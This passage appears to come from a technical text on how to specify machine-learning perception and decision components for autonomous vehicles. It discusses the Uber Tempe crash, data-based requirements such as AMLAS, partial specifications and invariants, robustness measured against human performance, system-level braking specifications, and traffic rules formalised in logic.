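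Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. When the company replayed the crash data through a newer version, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The newer version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

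The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The classes and goals were therefore one of several factors in the crash. But the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk that the system could not correctly classify someone crossing outside a crosswalk or predict their path.

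### Data as a specification

Classes such as "pedestrian" are hard to define completely, so there is a case for using data to specify them. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat test data as the requirements specification, which the developer and the customer agree on at the start, and training data as a large, indirect part of the design specification. Engineers can't choose a network's weights by hand, but they can choose its training examples, find its weak points and add examples that address them.

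Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the car supplier Denso, want developers to state the mix of conditions before collecting test data to match. This is more demanding than the usual practice of splitting one pool of recordings into training and test sets. In their example, 40% of the data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition also has its own required performance, so the network must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night.

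If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, these targets average 88%. A network that recognises 98% of pedestrians by day and 73% at night has the same average, but it misses the night target by 12 percentage points. Setting a target for each condition therefore reveals a failure that a single score would not show.

A finite set of examples still doesn't specify the correct output for an input that nobody recorded, as the toy case with 124 unlabelled scenes showed. A required percentage doesn't specify which cases the network must get right either. A network that must recognise 90% of pedestrians may miss any tenth of them, so if people pushing bicycles make up less than a tenth, it could miss every one and still pass. Kuwajima and colleagues accept that test data can't establish some properties, such as stability under small disturbances, and would check those separately.

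Developers can use data to specify a category by example and, with stated conditions, a required success rate. To explain why those conditions matter, or to specify what the car should do in a particular case outside the dataset, they need requirements that come before the data.

### From a hazard to a data requirement

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method that starts from hazards. In its example, a car may enter a junction without stopping if its detector misses a stop sign. The engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then account for the fact that the camera sees each sign in many frames and that the car needs room to brake. The resulting requirement is that the detector find any stop sign on the planned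 path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

A false detection can also be dangerous, because a needless stop risks a rear-end collision. Another requirement therefore limits false detections to less than 1% per frame. A third is that the detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Next, the engineers translate these requirements into something a model developer can measure. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects, false alarms and the fit of the boxes, and require at least 0.90. This translation can lose part of what the requirements meant. Suppose 20 stop signs each appear in the same number of frames, and a detector finds 19 of them every time but never finds the twentieth. If it draws good boxes and raises no false alarms, it scores 0.95 and passes, even though the car drives past the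 twentieth sign every time. Paterson and colleagues do ask engineers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and that justification has to rule out cases like this.

Only then do the engineers write data requirements, which cover four properties:

| Property | Requirement in the example | What the developers find or do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show UK signs | The camera differs but is comparable; the images come from Germany, so they remove irrelevant signs |
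| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | They train the annotators and check random samples |
| Balance | Every sign in the UK's Highway Code has equally many samples | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed signs |
| Completeness | The data include each viable combination of listed conditions | They find too little heavy rain and add synthetic images |

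Some of these fixes for scarce data change the specification. Once the wildlife warnings form one class, the detector's output no longer shows the planner which animal to expect, so the car must respond to all of them the same way. That may be acceptable, but the classes were merged because there were too few pictures. The synthetic rain likewise contains only the effects of rain that its makers thought to include.

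AMLAS also separates development data from final verification data. Development data should be balanced and complete, whereas verification data should contain more of the difficult but realistic cases. A score on the verification data therefore does not estimate how often the detector will fail on an ordinary drive.

In December 2024, ISO also published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers likewise derive an AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and datasets follow a life cycle and have their own requirements.

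A lane-centring example in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much judgement such a chain can contain. The car must stay within its safe area on a motorway, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the requirement that position error may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive camera frames. Unlike the average precision score, this requirement accounts for how long an error lasts.

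Shahbeigi and colleagues model how errors build up from frame to frame to turn the limit into a required accuracy for the lane detector, and obtain a minimum of 97.3%. They then lower the requirement to 88.9%, citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system. That allows about four times as many errors (11.1% instead of 2.7%). An engineer can trace the final number to the hazard, but the short paper does not give the calculation behind the reduction. It also leaves the requirements for the dataset to future work.

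### Which combinations to cover

The AMLAS completeness requirement depends on someone having listed the conditions that matter. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, found that practitioners often lack such a list. They interviewed two academics and eight people from companies in fields such as vehicles and telecommunications, and sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups. Three groups concern training data: missing guidelines for selecting data, an unclear design domain and unsuitable safety standards. The other three concern monitors that check the model while it runs.

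Six interviewees said that requirements did not define the variety or completeness of the data. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" In some cases the design domain depended on which data was available, which reverses the order AMLAS assumes.

In a companion study, *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from five companies in groups. They also found that the interviewees had no common measure of variation in data and that annotation specifications were often missing. Researchers in Gothenburg led both of these studies and the 2025 annotation study, mostly with European participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent surveys would be. The interviews identify problems that practitioners recognise, but don't measure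 how many faulty labels or accidents result.

Defining variety soon produces very large numbers. Take a pedestrian detector and six attributes with four values each:

- rain: none, light, moderate or heavy
- fog: none, thin, medium or dense
- light: day, dusk, lit night or unlit night
- part of the person hidden: none, a quarter, half or three quarters
- kind of pedestrian: adult, child, person pushing a bicycle or pram, or wheelchair user
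- place: marked crossing, junction, between junctions, or walking along the lane

This gives 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. Ordinary driving will not fill them. Suppose a combination consists of three values that each occur in 1% of scenes and three that each occur in 90%. If the attributes are independent, it appears in about one scene in 1.4 million. The developers therefore have to reduce the list, and each reduction commits them to something:

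| Step | Combinations left | What the step commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude heavy rain and dense fog | 2,304 | The car must not drive in either |
| Merge dusk with lit night | 1,728 | The detector works equally well in both |
| Merge a quarter hidden with half hidden | 1,296 | The difference hardly affects detection |
| Keep two kinds of pedestrian: with or without wheels | 648 | Children need no separate evidence |
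| Keep two places: at a crossing or junction, or elsewhere | 324 | Someone crossing between junctions counts as the same case as someone walking along the lane |

(The illustrative table of conditions in AMLAS, with three attributes of four values and three of three, also has 1,728 combinations.)

The developers could go further and drop the last two attributes, which would leave 81 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend dropping attributes that don't affect the model, such as air temperature for a lane detector, and recording the omission. But the developers need to trace an attribute through the whole driving function before they call it irrelevant. Dropping these two would remove the distinction between a woman pushing a bicycle where there is no crossing and an adult on a marked crossing. A pedestrian may look the same to the detector wherever they cross, but in Tempe the location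 affected the software that predicted the path.

Another way to save effort is to cover a few attributes at a time. The original list has 240 pairs of values from different attributes, and about twenty well-chosen combinations contain them all. Kuwajima and colleagues point to a coverage measure of this kind as a way to handle the rapid growth in the number of combinations. Covering every pair can still miss problems that occur only when three conditions are present together, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, which Paterson and colleagues describe as an especially hard case.

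Each combination also needs enough examples. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 random, independent examples of one combination, its true error rate there could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the developers need about 3,000 examples of each combination without a mistake, or about 972,000 for all 324 combinations.

Weighting the combinations by risk reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose the hazard analysis singles out people who are away from a crossing or junction on an unlit road at night, who account for 54 of the 324 combinations. With 3,000 examples for each of these and 100 for each of the others, the total falls to 189,000. The developers then accept much weaker evidence for the remaining 270 combinations, and they need to be able to justify that choice by reference to the hazards.

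Even a full set of combinations covers only the listed attributes. Examples within one combination still differ in clothing, posture, background and much else, and a network may fail on a difference that the list omits.

### Requirements that go out of date

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about what happens when a system changes faster than its documents. They call the accumulation of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements "requirements debt". One form is semantic drift, in which the written requirement no longer matches what the retrained model does. Another is a validation backlog, which builds up when developers update the software faster than they can recheck it.

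New sensors can cause the same problem, because a change in range or resolution affects the requirements for every component that uses the data. Regional differences add to the problem. One interviewee recalled that at first there was only Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, but tests are now being adjusted for each country. These reports again come from a small group, and Saeeda and Abraham did not measure how much debt any project had.

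In the stop-sign example, such a change could affect the labels because the 80-metre limit depends on the car's maximum speed. If the developers raise that speed by a fifth, the braking distance grows by 44%, and the detector has to find signs from further away. If annotators had labelled signs only up to 80 metres, the old training set would now contain visible stop signs marked as background, and the network would learn to ignore signs it is now required to detect.

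## Constraints that a learned component must meet on every input

Data requirements control what a network learns from, but not what it does with an image outside the dataset. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose adding a partial specification, a constraint that every input and its output must satisfy. Unlike a complete specification, which allows exactly one output for each permitted input, a partial one must allow at least one and may allow many.

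If F is the learned function and F(I) is its output for the input I, the general form is:

for every I, if I satisfies *pre*, then (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*.

The precondition *pre* selects the inputs that the constraint covers, and the postcondition *post* limits what the function may do with them. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), the postcondition for a pedestrian detector is that the predicted box must completely contain the box that the annotator drew. If the detector's boxes are too small, the paper proposes a conservative post-processing step instead of retraining the network.

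A detector whose boxes always fill the whole image would meet this postcondition, but the car would never move. Engineers therefore need a second constraint, such as a limit on how far the box may extend beyond the person. They can check the postcondition only on labelled images, and it covers only what the annotator included. If the annotator boxed only the visible half of a pedestrian, a detector can meet the condition and still ignore the other half.

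### Two conditions for a pedestrian

For a classifier that answers yes or no, Salay and Czarnecki use sufficient and necessary conditions:

if I satisfies C_suf, then F(I) = yes;
if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C_nec.

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian, Ped1, is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition, Ped2, is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. The table shows how both conditions apply to some cases.

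| Object | Meets Ped1 | Meets Ped2 | Answer the conditions allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Either |
| Person whose head is hidden | No | Yes | Either |
| Rubbish bin | No | Yes | Either |
| Lorry | No | No | No |
| Mannequin in a shop window | Yes | Yes | Yes, which is wrong |
| Adult on stilts, 9 feet tall | Yes | No | None |

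Salay and Czarnecki themselves mention the wheelchair user and the person whose head is hidden, along with a person who is missing an arm. Ped1 doesn't apply to these people, so the network may give either answer for them, as it may for the bin. Ped1 does misclassify the mannequin as a pedestrian, and Salay and Czarnecki say only that an object meeting Ped1 is a pedestrian "with high likelyhood".

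The adult on stilts exposes a different fault, because Ped1 requires the answer "yes" and Ped2 rules it out. This leaves no allowed output, but a partial specification must always allow at least one. The engineers could add the height limit to Ped1, which would make the detector reject a real person, or they could raise the limit. Ped2 can also fail for ordinary people, because a camera-based system must calculate height from the box size and an estimated distance. If it overestimates the distance by 25%, a person 1.96 metres tall seems to be 2.45 metres tall.

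### Invariants and equivariants

Another kind of constraint compares the outputs for two related inputs. An invariant is a change *g* to the input that must leave the output as it was:

F(g(I)) = F(I).

If a picture contains a pedestrian, for example, it should still contain one after everything in it moves one pixel to the right. An equivariant is more general, because the output has to change in a matching way:

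F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)).

A detector that draws boxes should be equivariant to such a shift, so that the box moves one pixel to the right as well.

An engineer can test either equation without knowing the correct answer for I. Invariants can also rule out many of the rules that fit the labels. In the toy case with 1,024 scenes, 124 had no label, and 2^124 rules fitted the rest. Suppose one of the ten features is whether the car ahead is light or dark, which should make no difference to braking. The scenes then form 512 pairs that differ only in this feature, and a label for one scene also applies to its partner. If the unlabelled scenes are scattered at random, only about 15 of them have a partner that is also unlabelled. That leaves seven or eight pairs without a label, and a few hundred possible rules at most. The benefit is much smaller if the unlabelled scenes share some other feature, such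 as a blocked road, because then both members of a pair are likely to be unlabelled.

The invariant also has to be true, and some that seem obvious are not. For example, if a planner had to respond to a mirror image of a street with the mirror image of its path, a planner for Boston would drive on the left whenever it saw a mirrored Boston street, where the law still requires it to keep right.

Salay and Czarnecki also list some looser constraints. A probabilistic constraint applies to a large set of outputs. If the heights of pedestrians are known to follow a distribution, a dataset in which most of them are about 90 centimetres tall probably has faulty boxes, although no single box proves it. A pattern-based constraint might require every image of a pedestrian to fit within an outline. A contextual constraint depends on the surroundings. For example, a pedestrian must be within a certain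 distance of the road and can't be in a shop window, which would rule out the mannequin. To apply this constraint, the software needs a description of the whole scene and must distinguish a shop window from a glass bus shelter with a passenger inside.

### Using the constraints during development

Engineers can use a partial specification at five points, starting with the dataset. They can check labels against the specification, look for cases near its boundaries and generate new examples. If snow should not affect the answer, adding snow to a labelled picture produces a new example with the same label. Salay and Czarnecki call such cases "known unknowns", because nobody has recorded them but their labels can be inferred from recorded examples. This method doesn't cover situations unlike any in the dataset.

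The second use of a constraint is to guide the choice of model. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so they are a good choice if the output should not depend on where a pedestrian stands. Salay and Czarnecki consider this kind of built-in support the most effective way to satisfy a constraint.

Developers can also put the constraint into training, usually as a penalty for violating it. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) builds a safety specification into a detector's architecture, loss function and output processing. The loss includes a tolerance because perfect accuracy is unattainable, and developers can match this tolerance to the error the planner can handle. A penalty makes violations less common but does not rule them out, because training balances it against all the other errors.

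Engineers then verify the trained network, mainly by trying to prove that it satisfies the constraint or by searching for an input that violates it. A violation is a definite fault, but a proof covers only what the constraint covers. A detector could therefore satisfy both Ped1 and Ped2 and still miss every wheelchair user.

The last use is checking outputs while the car drives. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. One part applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and another rejects images that differ too much from the training data. Both are meant to prevent needless braking, but they can also suppress a correct detection if a pedestrian looks unusual, or seems to float because the road rises and the software assumes flat ground.

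Whether such a check helps depends on what engineers measure. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) scores monitors in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, both by the detection errors they catch and by the collisions that follow. A monitor may catch more errors without preventing any collisions if those errors concern people who are nowhere near the car's path.

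### The grounding problem

Ped1 looks precise, and Salay and Czarnecki show how to write it in formal logic. An image satisfies it if it contains an object with parts *l*, *l′*, *t*, *a*, *a′* and *h* such that

Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h), Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′), l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′.

To check the formula on an image, a program has to decide which pixels belong to a leg. Legs appear in trousers, skirts and long coats, from every angle and at every stage of a step, so "leg" is no easier to define than "pedestrian". The formula relates concepts to one another but does not connect them to pixels, which is known as the grounding problem.

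Salay and Czarnecki propose using a specification language closer to images. They suggest the Deformable Part Model, an older detection method that represents a body as a flexible arrangement of parts. They would accept it as a specification because none of their four criteria requires conventional logic. A specification should describe a large set of cases, have a formally defined meaning, let people understand the set's limits, and allow a computer to draw inferences from it.

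A part model does well on the first two criteria because it determines exactly which images count as pedestrians. It only partly meets the third because, although a person can inspect how the parts fit together, the model learns some of its content from examples, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge. If those examples contain no one in a long coat, the learned definition of a leg may not include legs covered by a coat, and inspecting the arrangement of the parts will not reveal the omission.

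They also suggest avoiding words that are hard to specify, such as "pedestrian". "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, because laser scanners and radar can measure whether something is there. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement includes the first. This works when the car only has to avoid hitting things, but not when its response depends on what the obstacle is. For example, if the car can't avoid two obstacles at once, it has to know which one is a person. In Tempe, the software needed the obstacle's class to predict where it would go.

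The invariant F(g(I)) = F(I) does not involve legs or pedestrians, and any programmer can write *g* if it is a one-pixel shift. Writing a *g* that adds snow is harder. Salay and Czarnecki point to generative networks that can do it, but those networks learned what snow looks like from pictures, so the specification again depends on examples.

Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" and uses a renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene. If two descriptions *s* and *s′* are similar in meaning, the network should give similar answers for the pictures R(s) and R(s′). This connects concepts to pixels, because the renderer draws features included in the description, such as a pedestrian's legs, but the connection holds only for rendered pictures. Borg and colleagues, who trained their detector on simulated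 images, found that the simulator particularly limited the value of their negative examples, the images of things that are not pedestrians.

### How far an invariant should hold

An invariant can't hold for literally every input. Suppose a classifier's answer must never change when a picture is shifted one pixel to the right, leaving a blank column on the left. Pictures from SMIRK's camera are 752 pixels wide, so 752 shifts turn any of them blank. Since no shift may change the answer, the classifier would have to give every picture the answer it gives the blank one, whether or not the picture shows a pedestrian. Adding snow one flake at a time leads to the same problem. An invariant therefore needs a limit, and the engineers have to justify where they set it.

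Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit where people begin to make mistakes. This deals with the grounding problem by relying on people's ability to recognise a car, so nobody has to define what a car is.

To compare different alterations, they needed a common scale. The setting of an image filter won't do, because brightening a dark picture makes it clearer and brightening a pale one makes it worse. They used a published measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for a picture that has lost nothing and falls towards 0 as information disappears. The visual change is

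Δv = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the picture.

Hu and colleagues tested eight alterations that represent hazards such as poor light or an out-of-focus camera. For each alteration, they took 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and had five people judge every picture, which gave 80,000 answers. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose "car" or "not car". No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people began to do significantly worse.

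| Alteration | Δv at which accuracy drops | Δv at which answers start to change |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Up to the first threshold, a network must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. Up to the second, it must keep its answers as consistently as it does for pictures that have hardly changed, which engineers can check without labels. The thresholds range from 0.28 to 0.98, so the same Δv does not mean the same difficulty for every alteration, and engineers can't replace the table with a single number.

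None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result makes them look worse than they are. ResNet-50 recognised cars correctly in 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of those with Gaussian noise. To pass, the drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times its standard deviation had to be zero or less, and the standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points. With the same uncertainty, ResNet-50 would have needed to score a full point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which would put it above 100%. The sizes of the drops are more useful to an engineer. Accuracy fell by about half a point at most for the networks trained on ImageNet photos, but by as much as 8 points for those trained on the much coarser CIFAR-10 pictures.

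The thresholds also differ between the two image collections. For frost, accuracy began to drop at 0.84 on ImageNet and at 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A carmaker would therefore have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera. It would also have to repeat it for other tasks, since telling cars from everything else is only a small part of what a detector does.

A requirement of this kind is weaker than the equation F(g(I)) = F(I), because it concerns average accuracy. A network could meet it and still miss the same few cars whenever there is frost. The measured tolerance may also be too low for driving, because drivers in fog look for longer than a fifth of a second and can see things move. The requirement does not apply beyond the threshold. A careful driver slows down in fog that thick, but slowing down belongs in a standard for the whole task of driving, not in one for the detector.

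### Later measurements and camera faults

The same group repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 people, who had to choose among 16 categories, and used 14 alterations. Instead of looking for a threshold, they plotted accuracy against Δv over the whole range for people and for 21 networks. Their main index is

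1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (area under people's curve).

A value of 1 means that the network does at least as well as people at every strength of the alteration.

With Gaussian noise, three networks reached 1 in consistency, but none did in accuracy. The best three were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85, when people can hardly recognise anything. Of all the alterations, blur produced the largest gap between networks and people. These networks date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

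The method also revealed weaknesses that ImageNet-C, an established benchmark, had missed. ImageNet-C alters pictures at five fixed strengths, and for the nine alterations that the two tests share, its pictures covered only 33% to 59% of the range of Δv. When Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures that covered more of the range, the network's index for glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77. People responded similarly to four kinds of noise, whereas most networks performed better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. Engineers can therefore measure human tolerance once for a whole family of alterations, but they must test the network on each one.

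Δv covers only changes to pixels, such as noise and blur, and not a pedestrian bending down or stepping behind a car. It also doesn't help engineers decide which alterations to consider. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) start from a catalogue of things that can go wrong with a car's camera, from a badly aligned lens to scratches, vibration and low light. They give each one a few possible states, remove combinations that can't occur and list the rest as rows in a grid. Each row completes a requirement that, from 50 metres, the detector shall correctly locate pedestrians on or near the crossing under the conditions in that row.

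The faults are sorted into five groups, with grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. The total is only 252 rows because each grid combines faults from a single group. Combining faults across all five groups would give more than 80 million. The 252 rows leave out the combination of a scratched lens and low light, because scratches are in the usage group and low light is in the environment group.

Another difficulty is that some rows include scratches in the "high" state, which means they impair object detection. The detector can't be expected to perform normally in those rows, so they need a lower target or a different response from the car. The paper presents a proposal without experiments and leaves the question of which rows matter most to future work.

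### Specifying the braking system instead

All these methods try to specify the detector. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this may be unnecessary. They say engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system, which is often easier, and derive from it what the learned component must do. For example, engineers don't have to define a pedestrian to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from other objects.

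Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, apply this to automatic emergency braking. A camera and a neural network look for an obstacle ahead, and a controller brakes if there is one. The specification is

G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ τ),

where G means "at every moment", from time 0 to T, dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle, and τ is the minimum, for example 5 metres.

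Dreossi and colleagues then simulate the car twice, once with an imaginary detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. In some starting conditions the car keeps its distance in both simulations or fails in both, so the detector doesn't affect the outcome. They call the remaining conditions, where the car keeps its distance only with the detector that is always right, the region of uncertainty.

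As a simplified example, suppose the obstacle stands still, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as it detects the obstacle, τ is 5 metres and the simulation lasts four seconds. A car with the perfect detector needs its stopping distance plus 5 metres, while a car that never brakes needs the distance it covers in four seconds plus 5 metres.

| Speed | Fails even with a perfect detector | Detector decides the outcome | Safe for four seconds without braking |
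|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | Under 11 m | 11 to 45 m | Over 45 m |
| 72 km/h | Under 30 m | 30 to 85 m | Over 85 m |
| 108 km/h | Under 61 m | 61 to 125 m | Over 125 m |

At 72 km/h and 60 metres from the obstacle, the car has 30 metres to spare, which it covers in a second and a half, so the detector can miss the obstacle for that long without causing a violation. At 31 metres, a miss of a tenth of a second is too long. Errors that count equally in an accuracy score can therefore have very different consequences, and Seshia shows one harmless and one hazardous misclassification by the same network.

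Dreossi and colleagues search within the region of uncertainty for images that the network gets wrong. They vary only three things in a road scene: the other car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. In one experiment they tested 1,000 combinations on two image classifiers of the time. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, and Inception-v3 missed a car in one image although it got similar images right. They then put each error back into the full simulation to check whether the car would come too close to the other one. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that also tests perception through the behaviour of the whole system, on the grounds that a formal specification of perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

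SMIRK carries the derivation through to numbers. Its top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues divide this into two requirements for the learned component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. More specific requirements follow:

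- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
- no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed more than once
- an estimated position within 50 centimetres of the true one

Some of these numbers are clearly connected to the braking. SMIRK's top speed is 70 km/h. A car at that speed covers 78 metres in four seconds, so 80 metres is about right for a pedestrian who is standing still. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the guidance for AMLAS, the safety method they followed. They confirmed it by testing but did not derive it from the braking.

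The sequence requirement is also stricter than the per-image one. If a detector missed 7% of images and the misses were independent, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, which is above the 1% limit. To meet that limit, it could miss only about 3% of images. Checking only the 7% limit is therefore not enough to show that a detector meets the sequence requirement.

Specifying the whole system removes the grounding problem only in some cases. The formula with dist(t) avoids it because the formula applies to any obstacle and a simulator provides exact distances. But a car that never moves also satisfies the formula, and a car on an ordinary street constantly comes within 5 metres of parked vehicles. The engineers therefore have to require progress, limit the formula to objects the car might hit, and then decide whether it should brake for a plastic bag. SMIRK's top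 requirement contains the word "pedestrian", and SMIRK must not brake for animals, which its designers leave to another system. They also limit it to people in upright poses, so someone sitting or lying on the road is outside the specification, much as the wheelchair user was outside Ped1.

The specification must also state the situations in which a constraint applies. Rueß and Burton, for instance, call emergency braking safe if it prevents all but a tolerable number of accidents "in prescribed situations". Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify the assumptions about the surroundings under which the system meets its specification, and that the car monitor them while driving. SMIRK's assumptions, for example, include no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h. A monitor can detect a second pedestrian, but engineers still have to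 specify what the car should do then.

An end-to-end network may have no separate detector to which Ped1 could apply, so a specification of the whole system may be the only kind available. Engineers can still measure how close the car comes to other objects, but distance alone does not determine who should go first at a junction. The specification has to include traffic rules to cover that.

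## Traffic rules and their order of priority as a specification

Traffic law covers roads and situations that nobody has recorded, so it is an obvious source for a specification. A rule about overtaking, for example, also applies on a newly opened motorway. But legislators write for people, who fill in what the text leaves out. Someone has to write down those missing details before a program can apply the rule.

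### From legal text to an executable check

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German traffic rules for motorways and other dual carriageways into logic. One of these, in section 5 of the road traffic regulations (the StVO), allows drivers to overtake only on the left. The paper splits each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. It then identifies exceptions and adds the negation of each one to the premise.

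The law lets drivers pass on the right in dense traffic, in acceleration lanes, in lanes that diverge from the main carriageway, and on multi-lane roads in built-up areas unless the road is a motorway. It also has an exception for deceleration lanes beside slow traffic, but the finished formula has no separate condition for this exception.

"Overtake" also needs a definition. Earlier researchers had defined it as changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back, but German courts count passing alone as overtaking, and Esterle and colleagues adopted the courts' definition. Under that definition, but not the earlier one, a car that stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car on its left breaks the rule against overtaking on the right.

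The next step is to name the predicates, the yes-or-no statements that a program evaluates at each moment. Some can come from a map, such as whether the road is a motorway. Others come from the vehicles' positions, such as whether one car is behind another. "Dense" has to be defined numerically, and the researchers chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

They write the result in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not":

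G(premise → conclusion)

premise = ¬diverging ∧ ¬acceleration ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)

conclusion = ¬(behind ∧ X(behind U (right U in-front)))

G again means "at every moment", X means "at the next moment" and U means "until". The conclusion forbids a sequence in which the car starts behind another vehicle, stays behind until it is on that vehicle's right, and stays on the right until it is in front. Without the brackets around the last two predicates in the premise, the rule would apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic.

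Software can turn the formula into a monitor that reads the predicates at each time step. If a car on a motorway has seven vehicles within 20 metres and passes one of them on the right, the monitor reports a violation. If there were eight vehicles within that distance throughout, the traffic would count as dense and the same manoeuvre would be legal.

Esterle and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of people merging in Germany and China. If nearly everyone broke a rule, its formula was probably wrong, and the researchers used such results to correct their predicates. In the final version, about a quarter of lane changes still left too little room for the vehicle behind, and drivers in the German recordings followed too closely about 8% of the time. This could mean that people drive badly or that the thresholds are too strict, and the recordings alone aren't enough to tell which.

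### Who settles the vague terms

Courts, government guidance and researchers have all supplied numbers that the law omits:

| Term | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking (Germany) | 10 km/h | Court rulings on lorries, which Esterle and colleagues extended to cars |
| Dense traffic (Germany) | Eight vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues |
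| "Seriously reduced" visibility (UK) | Generally less than 100 metres | The Highway Code |

A court ruling at least has legal authority, but the researchers had no official figure for dense traffic and had to pick one. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), which formalises Chinese traffic law, proposes that experts or statistics supply the thresholds. Statistics on what drivers do can bring back the rolling-stop problem, because they may turn a common bad habit into the legal limit.

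Translating a traffic rule into a program can lose even a number stated in the rule. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program receives the car's beliefs and intentions and returns the actions the car "must" take, which are legal duties, and those it "should" take, which are advice.

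Rule 226 of the Code requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, generally to less than 100 metres, and allows fog lights as well. In the Prolog version, a car that reports seriously reduced visibility must switch on its headlights and *should* switch on its fog lights, which turns the permission into a recommendation. The Prolog version also omits the 100-metre figure, so the car's own software has to decide when visibility is "seriously reduced". Two manufacturers could use different thresholds and both pass the check.

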